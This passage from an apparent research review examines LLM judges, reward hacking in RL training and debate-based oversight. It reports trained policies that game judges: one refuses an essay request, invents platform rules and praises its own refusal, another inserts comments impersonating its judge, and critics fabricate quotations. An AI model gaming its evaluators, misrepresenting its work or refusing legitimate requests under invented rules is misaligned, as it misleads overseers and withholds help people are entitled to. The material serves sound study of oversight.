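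Their alternative scores the judge's written reasoning, which has to break the evaluation into smaller checks, using signals such as whether those checks match the final verdict and how well they cite evidence. This raised AUROC to 0.56–0.70 for the Qwen judges and reached 0.72–0.91 for GPT-4.1 mini, so it can direct reviewers to many of the errors. But it detects only problems that show in the reasoning, so a judge that misreads an image and then reasons consistently from the misreading could still score well. *VL-Calibration* (2026) points to the same weakness in models that answer visual questions. In a sample of 1,000 responses, confident wrong answers came mainly from details that the model had misperceived or invented.

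Developers can also correct a judge's confidence after the fact. For judges of generated images, *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) combined verdicts from several differently worded prompts. This made the gap between confidence and accuracy 36% smaller than simple averaging did. But a correction fitted to one kind of output may fail on another, and training can change the policy's outputs enough to make an old correction wrong. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

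### When judges decline to decide

A judge can also be allowed to answer "unknown". In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 label each answer option in 1,000 medical questions as true, false or unknown. Given no evidence, GPT-5.5 chose "unknown" for only 2.1% of options and DeepSeek-R1 for 0.3%. The published rates imply that allowing "unknown" reduced GPT-5.5's wrong verdicts only from 11.1% to about 10.1% of all options. Its stated confidence was a slightly better guide to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.69.

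Giving the models evidence prevented far more errors than letting them abstain did. With reasoning drawn from a validated medical database, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 4.4% of options when it had to decide and on about 3.9% when it could answer "unknown". The evidence also made GPT-5.5's confidence a better predictor of its remaining errors.

Abstention was more useful as a trigger for a second pass. Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write out its own medical reasoning and then judge each option against it. Whenever it answered "unknown", the system looked up the relevant terms in a medical dictionary and judged all the options for that question again. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%, partly because the second pass settled options that the first had left open. But questions that the model got wrong without ever answering "unknown" did not get a second pass.

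A judge that often abstains may not abstain on the right claims. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence and found that two larger models abstained more often than a small one on claims that annotators had settled. A judge's uncertainty is more useful when the judge has the source and the system records disagreement before the final verdict. This was the case in Hobbs and Hinson's factuality checker, where most false accepts had already shown lower certainty.

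Incomplete evidence can keep a judge from raising justified doubts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had four judges decide whether cited documents were still in force, using the texts and a record of which documents had replaced others. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a direct lookup. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges missed markedly more outdated citations than they had with the texts alone, usually without comment. This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. When the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the judges regained most of their lost ability to detect outdated citations, but their false alarms also returned. The fourth regained only part of that ability.

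## Experiments that train a policy against a judge that perceives less

A judge's error rate on a fixed set of outputs can be a poor guide to training, where even a very rare mistake by the judge can come to dominate what the policy writes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy earns the judge's score r(y) for an output y and pays a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of each output is proportional to

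(original probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the judge gives one kind of wrong output a score of 1 and everything else 0.5, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of that kind of output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model wrote it once in 10,000 outputs, the trained model writes it 69% of the time. A test of the judge on 1,000 of the original model's outputs would probably not have included an example.

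Real training stops short of this optimum, and it can't reinforce an output that the judge misgrades until the policy happens to produce one. But a long run can sample more than a million outputs, so the policy has many chances to do so.

### Rewards that never read the image

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The policy was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three rewards, none of which looked at the image during training:

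- The outcome-only reward used a label for whether the question was risky, and searched the response for stock phrases of refusal. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gave less weight to the decision to refuse, and added credit for words that the response shared with a reference answer.
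- The evidence-aware reward also gave credit for naming things on a prepared list of the image's contents, and took points off for words found in neither the list nor the reference.

The outcome-only reward gives the same 1.5 points for any answer to a harmless question, however wrong it is about the picture. It also favours refusal when the policy is unsure. If p is the probability that a question is risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when 6p > 3(1 − p), that is, when p > 1/3. In the main training set, 36% of the questions were risky. A policy that ignored every image and always refused would average about +0.12 points per question, while one that always answered would average about −0.12. A small penalty for each word further favours a short refusal.

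After training, the researchers used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the oracle, the standard for measuring the policy. The oracle saw the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, the response was a needless refusal or a generic answer that ignored the question. The hacking rate is the share of all the trained policy's responses that the oracle labelled as hacking.

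| Reward used in training | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, checked by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but most of the reduction came below 8 billion parameters. Under the outcome-only reward, training still made the 32B model's response worse on 54.9% of questions, according to the oracle. With the answer-aware reward, that share fell to 26.4%, and the average response improved slightly.

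Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether training had caused the failures or merely left old ones in place. They defined a newly rewarded failure rate:

P(hacking | the training reward scores the new response above the old one).

Under the first two rewards, responses that had gained reward were more likely than average to be hacks, for both the 2B and the 32B model. The researchers take this as proof that training creates failures. The rate alone can't establish that, because the model may have failed on the same question before training and received a lower score for it. The direct comparison of old and new responses is better evidence. Under the outcome-only reward, training raised the 2B model's reward while lowering the quality of its responses by an average of 0.98 points out of 10. Theory predicts this pattern when training maximises J_obs, how good the behaviour looks to the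 judge.

### When checking visual evidence backfires

The keyword check for visual evidence raised the hacking rate at all four sizes. A policy can pass such a check by naming objects without using them to answer the question. For instance, it could give a stock refusal and add that the image contains knives.

The increases in the table are small, between 7 and 11 responses out of 320 at each model size, so none would be convincing alone. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2B model with borderline questions added to both training and testing. The hacking rate was 36.7% with the keyword check and 30.6% without it, a clearer difference.

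They also replaced the keyword check with a vision model that judged whether the image supported the response's claims. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but they tested the keyword check on the safety questions and the vision model on questions about charts, so the difference in results could come partly from the task.

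The oracle is also a problem because the same vision model, Qwen3-VL-235B, both gave the reward and measured hacking. If it misread a chart the same way both times, a policy that learned to exploit the error would not be counted as hacking. Even in the safety experiments, where the oracle took no part in training, it belonged to the same model family as the policies, and humans did not check its labels on a large scale. The large differences between rewards would probably remain with a different oracle, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points might not.

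### Telling the judge about the image in words

A judge can also receive a description of the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried this because their reward model, which did see the image, often failed to notice when the policy invented details. They had built the reward model from a model like the policy, with similar weaknesses in reading images. Their method, Fact-RLHF, gave the reward model five captions of each photograph, or for some questions a written explanation of the right answer, both when it learned from human preferences and when it scored the policy.

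Ordinary RLHF raised the policy's score on a general test of helpfulness from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score on MMHal-Bench, a test of invented details, at 1.8. The policy had learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. With Fact-RLHF, the helpfulness score was 94.1 and the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. The captions may not account for all of the improvement, because Fact-RLHF also penalised long responses and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and evasive answers can score well on it.

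Captions also leave out most of what is in a picture. When asked where a photograph was taken, the model trained with Fact-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The reference answer was only that it was an airport in Houston, which the model could infer from a welcome sign. A caption about travellers with suitcases would not help a reward model check whether the extra detail was right.

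Later work has made the text more specific to the question. RLR3, the method of Yu and colleagues, deliberately hides the image from the judge. Before training, several strong models write a list of criteria for each question, such as reading the correct time from a clock. During training, a language model extracts values from the response and a program checks them. Where a program can't decide, the language model judges the response against a written reference. If the response fails any essential criterion, it receives zero reward.

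The image is hidden because a judge that can see it may work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. To test this, Yu and colleagues wrote responses that deserved no credit. When a response discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, the judge wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time without the image and 14.1% with it. For plausible wrong answers, the rates were 5.6% and 6.6%. Hiding the image lowered the rate for all four kinds of response they tried, but with only 250 responses of each kind, these differences are suggestive at best. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the image.

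This is consistent with the finding that judges do better with evidence, because the criteria already contain the facts from the image that should decide the verdict, and the judge loses little by not seeing the rest. But the judge now depends entirely on whoever wrote the criteria. If the criteria cover only the number of bowls on a table, a response can call the strawberries in the bowls raspberries and still receive full marks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may leave out intermediate visual details.

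Policies trained with RLR3 averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data. The same model scored 73.5 before training, and 76.4 to 77.4 after training with a reward for the final answer alone. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the image, since no policy was trained against a version of the judge that could see it. A policy could also still exploit the judge. When the researchers wrote responses designed to fool the judge, it gave undeserved credit 18% of the time, and training effectively searches for such responses.

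### Revising answers to satisfy a blind judge

A judge's errors can also affect outputs without training, when a model revises its work in response to the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues measured the harm a blind judge does this way by comparing its feedback with a control in which the model was only asked to revise. Programs or answer keys scored every result, so no judge graded the effect of its own feedback.

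| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met (IFEval) | Questions right (HaluEval) | Arithmetic right (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original output | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, a bare request to revise fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements that the output had already met. Revisions based on the blind judge's complaints fixed about as many failures (90) but broke 331 requirements. In 185 of those cases, the judge had wrongly complained about the requirement that the revision then broke. The rest were side effects of changes made for other reasons.

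The policy in this experiment was acting on the judge's false accusations rather than exploiting its false accepts. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of blind feedback, then to 71% after the second and 68% after the third. Having the policy act on only the most serious complaint reduced the loss by about 60%.

The blind judge on IFEval saw none of the task, so Kumar and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, whereas simply asking for a revision raised it by 6.

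On the other two datasets, the losses are harder to attribute to the judge, because its blind feedback did no more harm than a bare request to revise on HaluEval and much less on GSM8K. A model can reread its instructions and find a requirement it missed, but it has nothing new to consult after finishing a sum, so pressure to revise may lead it to change right answers. When the experiment was repeated with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind feedback led to similar losses, but informed feedback helped on all three datasets, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The benefit of showing a judge the evidence therefore depends on how well the judge uses it.

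### A policy that fooled three judges

A policy can also exploit a judge that sees everything relevant. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests, such as requests for essays, where the judge sees the whole request and response. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned by copying the large judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had the large judge score the results.

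Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, between each small judge and the large judge on a fixed test set. A score of 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with large judge | Large judge's scores as policies trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning not copied from large judge | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
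| 4B, reasoning copied from large judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from large judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on the fixed test set barely predicted how a judge would fare in training. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement, yet policies learned to exploit it. Almost all the policies finished with scores near 9 from the judge they had trained against. The reward was an average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a reward near 9 means the judge put almost all its probability on the top score. For the policies whose scores from the large judge had collapsed, the training judge was therefore confidently wrong, at least by the large judge's standard.

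The outputs contradict the apparent success in the last two rows. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to succeed. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

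The large judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from another model. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This policy added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

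A likely explanation is that the small judges learned the large judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that fooled one would fool the other. The judges that had not copied this reasoning had different weaknesses, and policies that exploited those did not fool the large judge. A second judge is therefore a poor check on training if the judge used in training learned from it. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

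Most people would immediately recognise the essay refusal as a failure, and newer judges may resist this exploit. The policies trained from two other models did less well on Arena-Hard-V2, so not every policy finds an exploit that works so widely. But the experiment is an unusually clear case of training producing wrong outputs that several judges accept. Nothing during training challenged the invented rules, though an opposing debater might have.

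### Training on the approval of hurried people

People who lack the time to check an answer are like a weak judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, usually within 3 to 10 minutes. They compared the model's outputs before and after RLHF. To keep the comparison fair, they counted false accepts only on problems the model got wrong both times. After training, people's false-accept rate was 24.1% higher on the reading questions and 18.3% higher on the programs, although the model had not improved at either task.

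The result became a standard example of training that makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF increases false accepts, but correcting one experiment doesn't establish that the true effect is zero.

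### Judges that fall behind

A judge can become less accurate even if no policy trains against it, because the models it grades keep improving. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model to a difficult mathematics problem. The judges trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and then graded answers from mostly newer ones, which solved 42–50%. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer both when that answer came first and when it came second.

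All nine combinations of judge model and training method were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the drop. To test whether the judges' outdated training also contributed, the researchers trained new judges on the stronger models' answers. The new judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than the old ones, so outdated training explains at least some of the drop.

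The new judges were also nearly as good as the old ones at grading the weaker models. Their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher, so a developer can usually replace an old judge without keeping it for older models. For two of the three judge models, updating an existing judge with newer answers worked about as well as starting again. However, nearly all the judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from familiar models, so fresh answers to old problems are not enough to keep a judge current.

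Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a new judge can change a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same. A developer who updates the judge during training therefore has to regrade some old outputs with the new judge. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in the policy may only reflect a more lenient judge.

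## Experiments that give the judge a debater or a critic

A second model can show a judge evidence that the model being graded left out. In consultancy, one model argues to the judge for an answer. In debate, an opponent with the same evidence argues against that answer. The judge then sees whatever the two models reveal, so it can distinguish cases that looked identical when it saw only the answer. How much this helps depends on whether the judge can trust what they reveal.

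### Two opponents and a few pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems and tried it on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

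With six pixels chosen at random, the judge recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. When the opponents chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was strict in that the honest program got credit for a picture only if it could beat all nine possible wrong digits, but the dishonest program had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the dishonest program could change its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

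Neither program could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels to reveal. It succeeded mostly by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest program could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game for people in which the judge decides whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot were not green, the opponent could reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden in effect concedes the colour. The opponent must then invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass, that fits everything else in the picture. One checkable pixel can therefore support many claims that nobody checks. The honest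 player usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment to later work.

An opponent can also help a judge that has all the evidence but lacks the ability to use it. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of these must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, the debater splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a manageable amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions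 such a judge could check unaided.

### When only the debaters have read the story

Later experiments replaced the digits with short science fiction stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human judges a hard question about a story they had not read, with one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two people who had read the story each argued for one answer. In a consultancy, one person argued for an answer that was right half the time. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

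*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and the consultant. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer in each study.

| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
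| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The second row is the exception. GPT-4 was a poor debater that quoted little of the story and often repeated its quotations. When it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled the judges 13% of the time, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts, about 25 for each method, and found that consultancy and debate had failed in different ways. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it. The debate errors came more often from people performing badly. In 46% of them the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

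Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model, which had not read the story, to pick the most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more from this selection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended this work to training and found a small but significant link between a model's ability to win debates and how well its debates helped a judge who could not see the story. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer was less productive, partly because it had no opponent to expose its tricks.

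Debate reduces confident errors but doesn't eliminate them. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 88% of verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right. Some of the other 12% may reflect faults in the answer key, since the debaters' own ratings suggest that a perfect reader would have matched it only about 92.5% of the time. The human judges in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' study were more cautious. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Language model judges were overconfident whether they read debates or consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident.

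### When nothing is hidden

If debate works mainly by delivering quotations from a hidden text, it should help less when the judge has the same material as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a tool checked their quotations. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

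When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Judges did better still when they could read the article. So developers should give the judge the source when they can, and use debate when the source is too long or the judge cannot read it.

When nothing was hidden in the text tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than answering alone. On the image questions, accuracy with debate was not significantly different from accuracy when answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline when half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer.

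Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for its own answer, as a policy normally would. A judge that heard only this model, the consultant, was about as likely to be convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. This is probably better for training overall, because a judge that is equally convinced by right and wrong answers would reinforce the policy's existing mistakes.

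### Debating an image the judge cannot see

In the story experiments, software could confirm that a quotation was genuine, but a debater describing a photograph to a judge that cannot see it has no comparable way to back up a claim. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested this harder case with four vision models of about 7 billion parameters. The questions came from three datasets: MME, which has yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning; MMMU, whose questions require college-level knowledge; and MathVista, which has math problems about figures.

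When two models gave different answers, each described the image in detail and defended its own answer for two rounds. A text-only judge with 32 billion parameters then read the descriptions and arguments, but could not check whether the descriptions were true. It was instructed to check whether each debater's claims were relevant, believable and consistent with that debater's own description.

The table covers only questions on which the named model disagreed with another.

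| Model | Its own answers right | Judge right after consultancy | Judge right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The gains in the upper rows are large partly because those models were weak. Their opponents were usually better, so a judge could improve on Molmo-O just by siding against it. The last row is the more demanding comparison. The judge was right in 60.5% of these disputes, while always accepting Qwen2.5-VL's answer would have been right in 55.0%. When one debater was much stronger than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, the judge was less accurate than the stronger model.

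Consultancy again made a judge too trusting. Every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than the model was right. In debates, models won roughly in proportion to their accuracy.

Adhikari and Lapata then used the judge's written reasoning to train vision models, and tested each model on a dataset that none of its training examples came from. Reasoning from debates raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that took no part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1%, while reasoning from consultancies lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debates and to 65.0% with consultancies.

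So debate can help a judge that cannot see the image, even without verified evidence. But the judge still accepted a wrong answer, or proposed one of its own, in about 40% of disputes. The debaters also weren't trying to deceive it, because each defended an answer it had reached on its own. The judge was more than four times their size and had learned from a strong reasoning model, so some of the improvement may come from its own reasoning about the descriptions.

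In this design, debate between similar models also misses the errors they share. When two models misread an image in the same way, they give the same answer and no debate takes place. Checking only a panel's disagreements misses shared errors for the same reason.

### A critic that the judge has to check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to tasks where the judge has all the evidence to test when a critic makes a difference. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from a few grids. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The strong model never had to argue for an answer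 it had judged wrong, in either role.

The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1 and read samples of its correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
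| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this estimate more reliable. The last two changes could be due to chance.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. For example, a critic might supply an input that it says makes a program fail, and the judge could trace the program to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. It isn't possible to tell from these five pairings which condition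 matters more, because the three successful ones met both conditions and the other two met neither.

The critic helped mainly by reducing false accepts. In the successful pairings, the judge's false-accept rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false-reject rate stayed about the same. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not produce the same benefit, so the gain didn't come merely from giving the judge more text or computation.

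Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts, so a developer who needs only a grade could stop after one critique. However, the judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of their critics' macro-F1 and also picked up their critics' weaknesses. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, and when a critic approves one, the policy, the critic and the judge may all agree on a wrong answer.

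### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge that lacks expertise may also hold a false belief that a debate has to overcome. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this with 507 people and several language models. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. For each question, a judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither the judge nor the debaters had a source to consult.

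Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for instance, is likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards. When a consultant argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

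Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the final accuracy was low. The percentages appear to come from 92 judges, which would make the margin of error about ten points either way, so accuracy after the debates was not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debates seem to have corrected false beliefs without making the judges reliable. Groups of people who took a weighted vote after a debate did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

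Language models gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. These two models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and could be misled on more questions. Using more model judges did not significantly help. When several judges of the same kind discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges who were right started out more confident.

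*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results for model judges. Debate beat consultancy with all five types of judge tested, and accuracy reached 78.5% when models took on the personas of human judges and the debaters knew those personas. But beating consultancy is a lower standard than the one Carro and colleagues used, which was improving on what the judge already believed.

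### Training a policy against a critic

In all but one of these experiments, the models that argued did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training is a harsher test because both the policy and the critic can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran it at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

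The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, but the policy soon overtook it. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, the policy model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the vote, and earned 1 − r for that role. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

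Baseline training collapsed, with rewards rising while the share of correct answers fell, as theory predicts when a policy learns to look good to its judge. The policy learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

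With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and the policy's accuracy reached a peak and held there. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a modest gain. Holding the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop the baseline before it declined.

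The critic soon learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues believe that training with debate will normally end this way unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, which prevented this outcome but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned more reward.

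The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. The judge often believed it, even though it had both texts and could have checked. Letting the policy reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies with better judges, but this result suggests that a second round can be worthwhile when the judge does little checking of its own.

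Other evidence suggests that success depends on the setup. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training on easier mathematics problems also raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. In their own experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the policy brought little or no benefit. They also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. All these results are for problems with a definite answer, where a judge can in principle check every step.

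### When the judge cannot check what the debaters report

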